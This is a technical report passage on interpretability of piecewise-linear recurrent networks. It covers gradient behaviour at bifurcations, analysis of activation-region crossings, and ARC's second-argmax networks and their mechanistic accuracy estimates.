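Training changes the weights gradually, so it can push a network through a bifurcation. It uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the training error responds to each parameter. Eisenmann and colleagues prove two theorems about this gradient in PLRNNs. Both assume that the network has a stable fixed point or cycle and starts in its basin of attraction, the set of states from which the network converges to it.

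- **Exploding gradients.** If the fixed point or cycle undergoes a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, the size of the loss gradient tends to infinity. In this bifurcation, a fixed point or a point of the cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues tends to 1.
- **Vanishing gradients.** If the fixed point or cycle undergoes a border-collision bifurcation, the loss gradient tends to zero.

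A single unit is enough to see why gradients explode. In the inactive region, where the map has slope a and constant c, the fixed point is c/(1 - a). For a = 0.99 and c = -1, the fixed point is -100. Its derivative is 1/(1 - a) = 100 with respect to c and c/(1 - a)^2 = -10,000 with respect to a. Both derivatives grow in magnitude without limit as a approaches 1.

These are derivatives of the long-run state. After T steps from a fixed start, the derivative with respect to c is 1 + a + ... + a^{T-1}, which is at most T when a is between 0 and 1, so this effect cannot make the gradient of a ten-step network infinite. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, find the same linear growth near smooth bifurcations with an eigenvalue of 1. They also show that one direction of change can dominate learning there, so parts of a task that need this change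 improve quickly while others stall or get worse. Their experiments used networks with smooth activation functions. A border collision need not have this effect, because no eigenvalue has to approach 1.

The theorem on vanishing gradients includes the biases, but its proof covers only the entries of A and W that multiply the colliding unit's value. When that value is zero, a small change in one of these weights has no immediate effect. The theorem fails for the bias c in the one-unit network. The fixed point 2c moves twice as fast as c right up to the collision, so the gradient with respect to c generally does not vanish. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to the slope is 4c, which does tend to zero.

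Eisenmann and colleagues point out that a fixed point can become unstable as it crosses the boundary where a unit switches on or off. Just beyond this border collision, gradients explode rather than vanish, and the loss can jump. They found a border collision at one of these jumps while training a PLRNN on a simulated neuron. In another network, which had learned to reproduce recordings from a rodent neuron, a degenerate transcritical bifurcation drove the state toward minus infinity and destroyed what the network had learned.

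They also prove that generalized teacher forcing can prevent the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. During training, this method replaces each state with a mixture of the network's own state and one inferred from the data. If the data's share is α, every step matrix is multiplied by 1 - α. Let r be the sum of the largest singular values of A and W. If r is above 1, any α between 1 - 1/r and 1 keeps every eigenvalue of the step matrices below 1 in absolute value. For the one-unit network, r = 2.5, so any α between 0.6 and 1 is enough.

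### Harmless crossings and essential ones

Many crossings make no practical difference to the answer. Suppose unit i switches at step t and no other unit changes. Let g be column i of V Φ(t, T), which gives the effect of that unit's value on the output scores. The crossing then adds or removes the matrix g r^T, where r is the gradient r_{t,i}. If the input goes a distance δ past the boundary, the old operator's scores are wrong by at most

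‖g‖ ‖r‖ δ.

The crossing is harmless if the change it makes to the scores is small compared with the gap between the top two. If g is zero, the unit does not affect the output. The unit also has no effect if g adds the same amount to every score and the answer is the position of the highest score.

The effects of several switches can also cancel, as they do in the hand-built network, whose output has the same linear map in all four regions. A crossing also stops affecting the state if every unit of an ordinary ReLU network is inactive at some later step, because the state is then zero. This is the recurrent version of the inactive layer that *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions for feedforward networks.

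Lee and colleagues suggest a way to measure how often crossing a boundary leaves the output's linear map unchanged. For a set of inputs that lie on no boundary, the number of distinct activation patterns is an upper limit on the number of different linear pieces, and the number of distinct output derivatives is a lower limit. A large difference between the two means that many crossings don't change the map.

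In other cases the crossing is the computation. A network can keep the larger of a stored number m and a new number x with

m' = x + ReLU(m - x).

The result is the larger of m and x. Each region's operator copies one of the two numbers, and which one is larger determines the region. Averaging the two operators would return the mean of m and x, which is wrong in both regions.

A ReLU unit can act as a gate. Suppose x is between 0 and M, and a control signal g is either 0 or 1. Then ReLU(x - Mg) passes x when g is 0 and blocks it when g is 1. Analyzing either region alone would show a unit that always copies x or one that always outputs 0, but not that g switches the unit between the two.

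### Diagnosing and repairing a failed analysis

When a crossing matters, we can deal with it in three ways. One is to split the inputs at the boundary and derive a separate operator for each side. This keeps every formula linear, but ten units that switch independently require 1,024 cases.

We can also shorten the window by ending the product at the last step where the masks match the run and starting a new product from the actual state. Each piece is exact, but we no longer have a single matrix for the whole sequence.

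The third option is to treat the switching unit by hand, leaving its ReLU in the formula. If only unit i at step t switches, the output is

p(x) + g ReLU(a_{t,i}(x)),

where p is the affine map with that unit set to zero and g is again its effect on the scores. This covers both sides of the boundary until another unit switches. If one switch causes another, we need to keep both ReLUs, one inside the other, as in ReLU(0.5 - 2 ReLU(x)).

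| Symptom | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the run up to some step, then drifts away | Assumed and recorded masks at that step | Shorten the window, or split the cases there |
| A computed fixed point has a sign that contradicts its mask | Neighbouring regions and short cycles | Discard the virtual point and repeat the calculation with other masks |
| Every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, but the state keeps oscillating | Whether the masks repeat | Use the product over a full cycle |
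| An eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, but the state stays bounded | Whether a unit switches as the state grows | Use the product over a full cycle, or a Lyapunov exponent if there is none |
| Two almost identical inputs have very different operators | The size of g r^T for each unit that differs | Merge the patterns if the effect on the scores is small, otherwise split them |
| The margin is much smaller than the normal variation in the inputs | Which unit and step set the margin | Treat that unit by hand |
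| The loss jumps during training | Fixed points and cycles before and after the jump | Analyze each set of weights separately |

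## A worked case: the 432-parameter second-argmax network

One of the networks that ARC released in January 2026 performs the second-argmax task on ten numbers, using 16 hidden units. Its 432 parameters are 16 weights from the input to the units, 256 between the units and 160 from the units to the ten output scores. It has no biases. On ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the network is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Zihao Chen trained it and was the first to analyze it. Despite substantial effort since then, ARC does not claim to understand it fully.

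A network of this size has far too many linear regions to check one by one. ARC left the ReLUs in the formulas and worked out what individual units compute. Martin Keane fixed the masks and multiplied the steps together. Both analyses are incomplete, but ARC's formulas explain some of the patterns Keane observed.

### Five units that track maxima

ARC numbers the units from 0 to 15. After rescaling them, it noticed that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. If n2 and n4 are their current values and x is the new input, their next values are approximately

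n2' = ReLU(n2 + n4) and n4' = ReLU(x - (n2 + n4)).

Let m = n2 + n4. Since ReLU(a - b) = max(a, b) - b, n4' = max(x, m) - m. Since m is never negative, n2' = m. Adding the two gives m' = max(x, m). So m is the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

Three more units take their input mainly from this pair and from each other:

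- n7' = ReLU(n2 + n4 - x)
- n6' = ReLU(n2 - x)
- n1' = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 - x)

Units 1, 6 and 7 each compare the new number with a maximum of earlier numbers. Unit 7 uses the maximum of all earlier numbers. Unit 6 uses n2, which leaves out the number immediately before the new one. In unit 1, the terms n6 - n7 change the overall maximum into a maximum that leaves out the number two steps before the new one. ARC calls these features leave-one-out maxima.

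Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the result is the second-largest. If M is the largest number so far and S is the second-largest (or 0 if that is negative), the units compare the new number with these values:

| Unit | M arrived 1 step before | M arrived 2 steps before | M arrived 3 or more steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | M | M | M |
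| 6 | S | M | M |
| 1 | M | S | M |

This helps the network find the second-largest number. Suppose the inputs so far are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and the new number is 0.9. Unit 7 compares 0.9 with 1.2 and stays active, with a value of 0.3. Unit 1 leaves out 1.2, compares 0.9 with 0.5 and switches off. Together, these results imply that 0.9 is the second-largest number so far and that the largest arrived two steps earlier. The activation pattern therefore contains information about positions.

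Another commenter on ARC's post arrived at a similar description by fitting the network's activations. The commenter modelled the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state as a weighted sum of M and S, with weights that depend on how long ago M arrived. In ARC's formulas for units 1, 6 and 7, one weight is always 1 and the other 0, so the formulas are a special case of this model. The fit also covers unit 8, which ARC's formulas do not.

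The fit has an R-squared of 0.992 overall and closer to 0.95 for some subsets, which leaves errors of about 9% of the values' standard deviation overall and 22% in those subsets. Errors of this size can matter in units that compare two numbers, because the numbers are often close together. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, had not examined ten of the other units, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

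ARC extended the idea with a hand-built network that uses 22 hidden units to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. These maxima include zero as one of the numbers, so they cannot identify the second-largest number when it is negative. That happens in 11 of every 1,024 random sequences, or about 1.1%. This is close to the network's error rate, although other errors may contribute.

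The trained network has only 16 units, so it must work differently, at least in part. ARC has not matched most of these units to units in the hand-built version. It has explained five of them, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC also has not calculated how much error its rounded weights introduce. That error grows for units such as unit 1, which depend on several approximate units.

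### Why the pattern settles after an impulse

With ARC's approximate weights, we can calculate the impulse response of the five units by hand. The first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0:

| Step | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and later | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern changes for three steps and then stays the same. Keane reports similar behaviour in the whole network, where the set of active units is "quite stable after an impulse".

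Once the pattern has settled, the masked matrix for units 2 and 4 has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the eigenvalue of 1 keeps the maximum in unit 2 indefinitely. Without the mask, the rows are (1, 1) and (-1, -1). The square of this matrix is zero, so the original weights alone would wrongly imply that the pair retains nothing after two steps. In the hand-built two-unit network, ignoring the mask led to a different error, predicting growth that never happened.

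Unit 6 at step 2 and unit 1 at step 3 receive an input of exactly zero in this calculation, so both are on an activation boundary. In the trained network, small deviations from the rounded weights determine whether these units are active. Their values are close to zero either way, but a mask derived from the rounded weights may not match one recorded from a run.

### Keeping only the two largest inputs

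Keane simplified the problem by keeping the two largest inputs and setting the rest to zero. Accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100%, so the network's errors on ordinary sequences depend on the eight smaller numbers. He also ran the network with every input except the largest set to zero, to see its impulse response.

The 100% accuracy cannot hold for every pair of positive numbers unless the weights produce exact ties. Suppose we keep the larger number fixed and shrink the other toward zero. The scores change continuously, so they approach the scores for the larger number alone, which don't depend on the smaller number's position. To be right for all nine possible positions, the network would have to score them equally in this limit. Training is very unlikely to produce such ties, so the network should fail on some pairs with a very small second number.

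Such pairs are uncommon in random sequences. The two largest of ten normal draws average about 1.54 and 1.00, so accuracy on random samples can easily be at or near 100%. To find the exact failures, we could use the line-segment procedure from the section on deriving patterns, with one segment for each of the 45 pairs of positions.

The simplification made it easier to see what different units do. Keane used the units' behaviour and recurrent weights to divide them into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", with units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so a full explanation probably can't ignore many of them.

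He also found that the order of the two numbers affects which comparators the ReLU clips to zero:

- If the largest number comes first, each gap between the two numbers has its own clipping pattern.
- If the second-largest comes first, the arrival of the largest number switches off all the comparators.

Both findings follow from ARC's formulas for the three units it describes, units 1, 6 and 7. When the largest number comes first, unit 7 compares the new number with M and stays active. Unit 6 switches off only if the gap is one step, and unit 1 only if it is two steps. When the largest number comes second, it exceeds every earlier number, so all three units switch off. These units cannot distinguish gaps of three or more steps from one another, so other comparators must do that.

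### Computing the final state

Suppose the first nonzero number is p at position i and the other is q at position j. When q arrives, the effect of p on the values before clipping is p times a fixed vector w_g, which depends only on the gap g = j - i. In this report's notation, the three lines of Keane's code are

1. a = p w_g + q U
2. h_{j+1} = D_{j+1} ReLU(a)
3. h_10 = Φ(j+1, 10) h_{j+1}

The first line adds what remains of p to the new input q. The second clips the result, and the third carries it through the remaining steps, in which every input is zero. The output scores are V h_10.

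Each of the 45 pairs of positions has two possible orders, so the code needs 90 operators. It looks up each operator by the gap, the order and the number of remaining steps, but not by the sizes of p and q. An operator is therefore exact only if no unit switches on or off when the ratio of p to q changes without reversing their order.

ARC's five units meet this condition. When q arrives, each unit either keeps the same status for all positive p and q or switches at p = q, where their order changes. For the network as a whole, Keane says only that boundary crossings are relatively infrequent as the positions and magnitudes vary. A single crossing could make an operator inexact for part of its range, although the effect on the scores might be small.

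Wherever the masks are right, the scores for a given pair of positions and order are

V h_10 = p A + q B,

where A = V Φ(j+1, 10) D_{j+1} w_g and B = V Φ(j+1, 10) D_{j+1} U. Each has ten entries, one for each possible answer. These two vectors completely describe how the scores depend on p and q.

### What the eigenvalues and singular values show

Keane instead summarised the operators by their eigenvalues and by the singular values of V Φ:

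| Quantity | Largest number first | Second-largest number first |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of Φ | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Gap between the largest eigenvalue and the next | Small | Larger |
| Share of output variance | 94% to 98% in the top three singular values | 87% to 93% in the top one |

He concludes that "quite different dynamics are in play" for the two orders. The spectral radii support some difference, but the operators cover between zero and eight steps, depending on the positions of the two numbers. A spectral radius of 2.91 over eight steps is a factor of only about 1.14 per step. With no steps left, the operator is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1, so the range given for the order in which the second-largest number comes first must leave out those cases.

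The two ranges do not overlap, so for any pair of positions with steps remaining, the operator for the order with the second-largest number first has the larger spectral radius. Both orders leave the same number of steps for a given pair, so the contrast in the table cannot come only from comparing products of different lengths.

It is less clear whether the network's state actually grows. The code leaves D_{j+1} out of Φ, and when the largest number comes second, all the comparators have just switched off. Some of the large eigenvalues may depend on these inactive units. Recalculating the spectrum for Φ D_{j+1} would test this.

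We can also compare the spectral radii with ARC's formulas. If units 2 and 4 store the maximum perfectly and receive nothing from other units, every operator in both orders has an eigenvalue of 1, so the spectral radius should never be below 1. Keane's smallest value is 0.76. If that operator covers eight steps, a memory that retains about 97% of its value per step would explain the difference, since its eigenvalue would be about 0.76 after eight steps. If it covers only one step, the rounded weights are a poor approximation to the trained ones.

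The singular values show that V Φ responds strongly to only a few directions of the hidden state, and Keane describes it as effectively two- or three-dimensional. But for a fixed pair of positions and a fixed order, the final scores depend on only two numbers, p and q. If the masks are also fixed, the scores can vary in at most two directions, whatever the weights are. The singular values instead describe how V Φ responds to all possible 16-dimensional states, including many that never occur.

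The task also leads us to expect low dimension. Once the positions and order are fixed, there is only one right answer, so a single output direction can be enough. The inputs determine which operator applies, and that largely determines the answer. The vectors A and B would therefore be a better test than the singular values.

### The spiral and the offset

Before working out the operators, Keane described how the final state might encode the answer's position. He found that the hidden state spirals over time and that the output weights convert its angle into scores for the ten positions. He calls this the "phase wheel".

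In a simplified version with one input, the state turns by an angle θ and changes in length by a positive factor at each step. If the input arrived n steps before the end, the state has turned by nθ. If the output weights for the position k steps before the end are (cos kθ, sin kθ), that position's score is proportional to cos((n - k)θ), which is largest when k = n. The angle therefore determines the answer as long as the ten angles are all different, and the state's length doesn't affect it.

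With two inputs, the network also has to choose between them. If they are at positions 2 and 6, the answer is 6 when the larger number is at position 2, and 2 when it is at position 6. Keane found that the main spiral has the same shape in both cases, and that a smaller difference between the final states separates them:

h_forward = h_reverse + f(m) - f(s).

Here "forward" means that the largest number comes first, m is its position, s is the position of the second-largest, and f assigns a vector to each position. The difference, which Keane calls the offset, raises the score of the second-largest number's position and lowers the score of the largest number's position. The offset is about a quarter the size of the main spiral.

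The formula would be easy to check. It implies that the offset for positions 1 and 3 equals the offset for positions 1 and 2 plus the offset for positions 2 and 3, because f(2) cancels. If such sums were far off, ten vectors could not describe all the offsets.

The offset also follows an approximate spiral, in roughly the same part of the hidden space as the main one. Keane compared the two spirals' principal components, the directions in which each varies most. The offset's first component has a cosine of 0.92 with the main spiral's second (about 23 degrees), and its second has a cosine of 0.67 with the main spiral's first (about 48 degrees). Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in absolute value, so both matches are closer than chance would predict, though the second is loose.

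The correlation between the two spirals at individual positions is only 0.04, which would make sense if they lay in the same plane a quarter turn apart. Adding a perpendicular vector a quarter as long as the main one would turn the state by about 14 degrees, which could move the readout from one candidate position toward the other. Keane describes the offset as a correction of this kind, but the quarter turn is only one possible reading of his figures.

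These are correlations in the hidden states, and someone replying to Keane asked him to deduce them from the weights. The eigenvalues of D W could partly answer this. If the spiral comes from a rotation while the pattern stays fixed, D W should have a pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle matches the turn per step. Keane's figures include spectral radii but not these angles.

Something must also keep the rotation from switching units off. The stored maximum could do this, since its eigenvalue is close to 1. Or ten steps may be too few for the state to reach a boundary. The margins at each step and the eigenvectors of D W would help distinguish these explanations.

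### How far the results extend

All of Keane's results come from forum comments and unreviewed code, and they concern one trained network. He said his early account had "a fair amount of hand waving". The operators are better supported, because anyone with the weights can compare the predicted states with actual runs. ARC also supplies five other networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. Repeating the calculation on them would show whether the contrast between the two orders is typical.

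The simplified input is the larger problem. The third- and fourth-largest of ten normal draws average about 0.66 and 0.38, so setting them to zero changes the input substantially. In a full sequence, a new nonzero number arrives at every step, and the masks may never settle as they do after an impulse. Since the network makes almost no mistakes on the simplified inputs, analyzing those inputs alone cannot explain its 4.7% error rate on ordinary sequences.

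A copy of Keane's LessWrong page stored in March 2026 did not include a longer write-up. ARC's later work on mechanistic estimates deals with a different kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a type of feedforward network, whose weights are random and untrained. For wide networks, the method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder. ARC has also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve these algorithms for random MLPs.

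## Testing whether the linear pieces explain the network's accuracy

Even if all of Keane's operators are exact, they do not explain why the 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. Accuracy is an average over inputs, so it also depends on how often each operator applies and how often the answer is right when that operator applies. In order of increasing strength, we can test the explanation by measuring how many natural inputs the analyzed patterns cover, predicting the network's answers on new inputs, or calculating its accuracy from the weights.

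### Coverage

Coverage is the share of natural inputs whose pattern sequence we have analyzed. For the second-argmax networks, natural inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. To estimate coverage, we run the network on random inputs, record the masks and count how many match a sequence we have analyzed.

If the analyzed patterns cover a share c of inputs and the network is right on a share r of those, its overall accuracy is between cr and cr + (1 - c). In the hand-built two-unit network, the two sequences that start with unit 1 cover half of all inputs, so proving that the network is always right on them shows only that its accuracy is at least 50%. The 432-parameter network is wrong on only 4.7% of inputs, so even if the analyzed patterns cover 95% of inputs, almost all the errors could be in the remaining 5%.

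Keane's simplified inputs contain eight zeros, which almost never occur in ten draws from a normal distribution. His patterns may still cover some natural inputs, because the same units might stay active if small numbers replaced the zeros. Comparing his masks with those from full sequences, from the arrival of the second of the two largest numbers onward, would show what share of natural inputs his patterns cover, but he does not report this share in his comments.

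Random runs can also miss rare patterns. Even if 10,000 random inputs all have analyzed patterns, as many as 0.03% of all inputs could plausibly have unanalyzed ones. That is more than enough to include every input the trained 10-parameter network gets wrong.

### Predictions on new inputs

A harder test is to fix the masks and operators in advance, then predict the network's answers on inputs not used in the analysis. Always predicting the correct answer, which requires no knowledge of the weights, provides a baseline that matches the 432-parameter network 95.3% of the time. A more informative test is therefore whether the analysis predicts which inputs the network gets wrong and which wrong position it outputs.

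When errors are rare, random inputs will produce few of them. A good analysis lets us predict which inputs cause errors, so we can test it on those inputs. ARC's analysis of the trained 10-parameter network implies that the network fails only when the two numbers differ by less than about 1 part in 2,048. Running the network on a few hundred such pairs would be a severe test of that claim.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

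Successful predictions are still evidence from examples, whereas a mechanistic estimate comes from the network's weights and structure. Strictly, ARC asks for an estimate of the loss the network was trained to minimise, but uses accuracy in these examples because the two are closely related.

Such an estimate can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten positions, one could guess an accuracy of 10% without analyzing the weights. ARC therefore judges an estimate by two criteria.

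**Squared error against compute.** This compares the estimate with random sampling at the same computational cost. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error from n random runs is

p(1 - p)/n.

For the 432-parameter network, p(1 - p) is about 0.045, so a hundred runs give a typical error of 2.1 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a competing method must match or beat that error using about 290,000 multiplications.

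Guessing 95% would beat sampling on this one network without any computation, so the comparison has to average over many networks. ARC's preferred test uses networks trained from different random seeds. Another test, which needs less compute, adds enough noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, then averages the squared error over many noisy copies. A fixed guess of 95% fails both tests if the accuracies vary widely.

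ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can match random sampling at any computational budget if given suitable "advice" about the network. The summary of a talk titled *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to practical value.

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary accuracies, but it needs many runs to estimate the rates of rare failures. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 to within about 10% of its value takes about 1.3 million runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* recommends looking for alternatives partly because random sampling is extremely slow at estimating how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe if catastrophes are rare.

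**Surprise accounting** measures, in bits, how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had one chance in 2^k of succeeding by luck adds k bits to the total. The total includes the surprising results that the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the explanation. If we left out the first part, an explanation could keep its total low by listing thousands of favourable facts about the network.

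ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If only one in 2^k random choices of weights would perform as well, selecting the network took k bits. The explanation counts as a full understanding if its total surprise is at most k bits.

### The trained 10-parameter network in full

After ARC rescales the hidden units so that U = (1, -1), the trained two-unit network has the same signs as the hand-built one. Its W has rows (-α, β) and (γ, -δ), where α and δ are positive and at most 1, and β and γ are at least 1.

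Let Δ be the second score minus the first. Unit 1 votes for the first position and unit 2 for the second, so

Δ = v_2 n_2 - v_1 n_1,

where n_1 and n_2 are the units' final values and v_1 and v_2 are positive numbers calculated from V. The network picks the second position when Δ is positive, which is correct when x_1 is smaller than x_0.

Suppose x_0 is positive. After the first step, unit 1 has the value x_0 and unit 2 is inactive. At the second step, their values before clipping are x_1 - αx_0 and γx_0 - x_1, so unit 1 is active if x_1 is above αx_0, and unit 2 is active if x_1 is below γx_0. Between these limits, both are active. If x_0 is negative, unit 2 has the value -x_0 after the first step, and the values before clipping at the second step are x_1 - βx_0 and δx_0 - x_1.

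This gives six linear pieces, on each of which Δ = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1:

| Inputs | Active at step 2 | a_0 | a_1 | Sign of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_0 > 0 and x_1 > γx_0 | Unit 1 | αv_1 | v_1 | Negative |
| x_0 > 0 and αx_0 < x_1 < γx_0 | Both | αv_1 + γv_2 | v_1 + v_2 | Changes near x_1 = x_0 |
| x_0 > 0 and x_1 < αx_0 | Unit 2 | γv_2 | v_2 | Positive |
| x_0 < 0 and x_1 > δx_0 | Unit 1 | βv_1 | v_1 | Negative |
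| x_0 < 0 and βx_0 < x_1 < δx_0 | Both | βv_1 + δv_2 | v_1 + v_2 | Changes near x_1 = x_0 |
| x_0 < 0 and x_1 < βx_0 | Unit 2 | δv_2 | v_2 | Positive |

In four pieces, only one unit is active at the end, and its contribution determines the sign of Δ. Each of these pieces lies entirely on one side of the line x_1 = x_0, and the sign is correct for that side, so the network makes no mistakes in these pieces.

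In the other two pieces, the votes compete and the scores tie where x_1 = (a_0/a_1)x_0. The network is right throughout both pieces only if a_0 = a_1 in each, which requires

v_1(1 - α) = v_2(γ - 1) and v_1(β - 1) = v_2(1 - δ).

In the hand-built network, α, β, γ and δ are all 1, so it meets both conditions and the two pieces where both units are active disappear. Many other weights also work. For example, if we keep the hand-built V, a network whose W has rows (-0.8, 1.3) and (1.2, -0.7) is correct on every input except ties.

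Training came close to meeting these conditions. If ρ and σ are the two values of a_0/a_1, the error rate on normally distributed inputs is

(|arctan ρ - π/4| + |arctan σ - π/4|) / 2π.

The coefficients a_0 and a_1 agree to about 1 part in 2^11 in both pieces, which gives the estimated error rate of 1 in 13,000 mentioned earlier. ARC reports that this estimate is very close to the measured rate. Using the exact coefficients would make it accurate up to rounding error.

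ARC's surprise tally for this argument is as follows:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the units, which gives an equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each entry of W is above or below 1 in magnitude | 14 |
| Deduce the form of the linear pieces | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four pieces with one active unit | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2^11 in the other two | About 22 |
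| Surprise that remains about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The tally could be slightly lower, at about 36 bits, because the later four checks are redundant. In the four pieces with one active unit, a_0/a_1 is α, γ, β or δ, and the 14-bit check has already compared these with 1.

ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimization that selected the network. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, which accounts for most of the bits. But ARC did not measure this amount directly. The storage size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit, 320 bits if each of the ten weights is a 32-bit number.

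### The 32-parameter network

The next network ARC analyzed has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks this network is already too deep to be adequately explained by checking every piece, so ARC uses approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, so changing the sign of all three leaves the correct answer the same. Suppose a network's hidden units form pairs, and swapping the units in every pair has the same effect on the hidden state as changing the sign of the inputs. If the swap also leaves the output scores unchanged, the linear regions come in matching pairs, and we need to check only one region from each pair. The match is only approximate in a trained network, so treating it as exact saves computation but introduces some error.

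In his notes, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton gives two mechanistic estimates of this network's accuracy. They use different amounts of computation, depending on which approximate symmetries they exploit. When ARC tested the method on noisy copies of the network, it was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

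| Network | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate | Full understanding, according to ARC | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters, 2 numbers | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling | Yes | 100% |
| 32 parameters, 3 numbers | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 parameters, 10 numbers | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | No | 99%, with 22 hidden units instead of 16 |

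The piecewise analysis has an advantage over sampling with two numbers but not with three. This is partly because each piece needs its own check, while a random run takes the same amount of computation whichever piece the input falls in.

### Why checking every piece does not scale

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, while the number of weights barely grows, because the network reuses U and W at every step and a longer sequence only adds rows to V. Eventually, a piece-by-piece explanation contains more bits than the weights. ARC does not accept such an explanation as full understanding, because the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the optimization that selected them.

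The 432-parameter network's weights take up 13,824 bits if each is a 32-bit number. If only four activation patterns were possible at each step and they could follow one another in any order, ten steps would give about a million pattern sequences. An explanation that used even one bit per sequence would be about 75 times larger than the weights. The rough region count in the section on deriving patterns was far higher than a million, at 3 × 10^15.

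The growth in the number of pieces also makes the calculation less efficient than random sampling. If checking a piece takes as much compute as running the network once, the compute for a million checks could instead be used to run the network on a million random inputs, which would give its accuracy to within about 0.02 percentage points. Checking every piece would give the exact accuracy, but a method that has checked only a small fraction of them has to estimate the rest.

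Formulas such as ARC's running maximum avoid some of this growth, because one formula holds in many regions. But ARC has such formulas for only five of the 16 units. It expects that a competitive estimate will have to use symmetries as well as this kind of analysis, and that an algorithm will have to do most of this.

### ARC's open challenge

ARC has invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success "a major research breakthrough". Full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting would be even harder, and ARC is less focused on it.

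The commenter who asked Martin Keane to deduce his correlations from the weights wanted him to produce such an estimate, and said he seemed to be getting close.

Keane's operators could already give a mechanistic estimate for his simplified inputs. For a given pair of positions and order, the scores are p A + q B, where p and q are the two nonzero numbers. The correct position has the highest score for some range of the ratio q/p, and comparing its score with the other nine gives the ends of that range. The known distribution of the two largest draws gives the probability that the ratio falls inside it. Summing these probabilities over all 90 cases, weighted by how often each occurs, would give an accuracy without any random runs, provided the masks also come from the weights.

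That figure should be close to the 100% Keane measured, so it still would not explain the 95.3% on ordinary sequences. No one has posted such a calculation in the comments on ARC's post.

### Is a partial account enough?

Many researchers would not hold an explanation to this standard. ARC released its networks during a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" visions of interpretability. ARC thinks even the ambitious side has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding very complex ones.

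A partial account of the network can be useful even if it doesn't estimate accuracy well. Sampling already measures the 432-parameter network's accuracy with little compute, so another way to estimate it has little direct use. Someone who wants to repair the network needs to know which units fail and on which inputs. ARC's partial analysis didn't produce an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, but it was enough for ARC to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

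An accurate estimate also might not help anyone understand the network, because an algorithm could calculate it through millions of intermediate values that nobody can interpret. ARC accepts this and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". It also says that partial success at estimating rare events could be useful in practice.

Knowing how the network behaves on some inputs can improve sampling estimates of its accuracy. Suppose we could prove that the analyzed patterns cover exactly 90% of inputs and that the 432-parameter network is always right on them. All its errors would then be in the other 10%, where it would be right only 53% of the time. Random runs would only have to estimate the accuracy on that 10%, which would cut the squared error of the overall estimate by about 44% for the same number of runs.

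A partial account of the network cannot limit how often failures occur in the part it leaves out. It may still be enough for predicting typical behaviour or finding a common error, but neither a modest sample nor an analysis of the common patterns can show that a failure is rarer than one in a million.

### The 2026 estimation contest

ARC's contest with AIcrowd tests estimation methods on feedforward ReLU networks with random weights, not on recurrent ones. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC says it hopes to adapt such methods to each step of training.

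Contestants write an algorithm that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each unit in the last layer over standard normal inputs. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by 0.5 if that fraction is smaller. The organizers compute the reference values by running each network on very many random inputs. Contestants may use any method that follows the rules, including sampling.

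An analytic method can avoid both sampling and listing regions. If a unit's value before clipping is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, its average after the ReLU is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability and φ the density of the standard normal distribution. The factor Φ(m/s) is the probability that the unit is active, so one formula covers both sides of the activation boundary. It is exact in the first layer. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normal, so contestants also track cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's spread, asymmetry and other features of its shape. The remaining errors can build up from layer to layer. ARC's own methods of this kind break down as depth grows.

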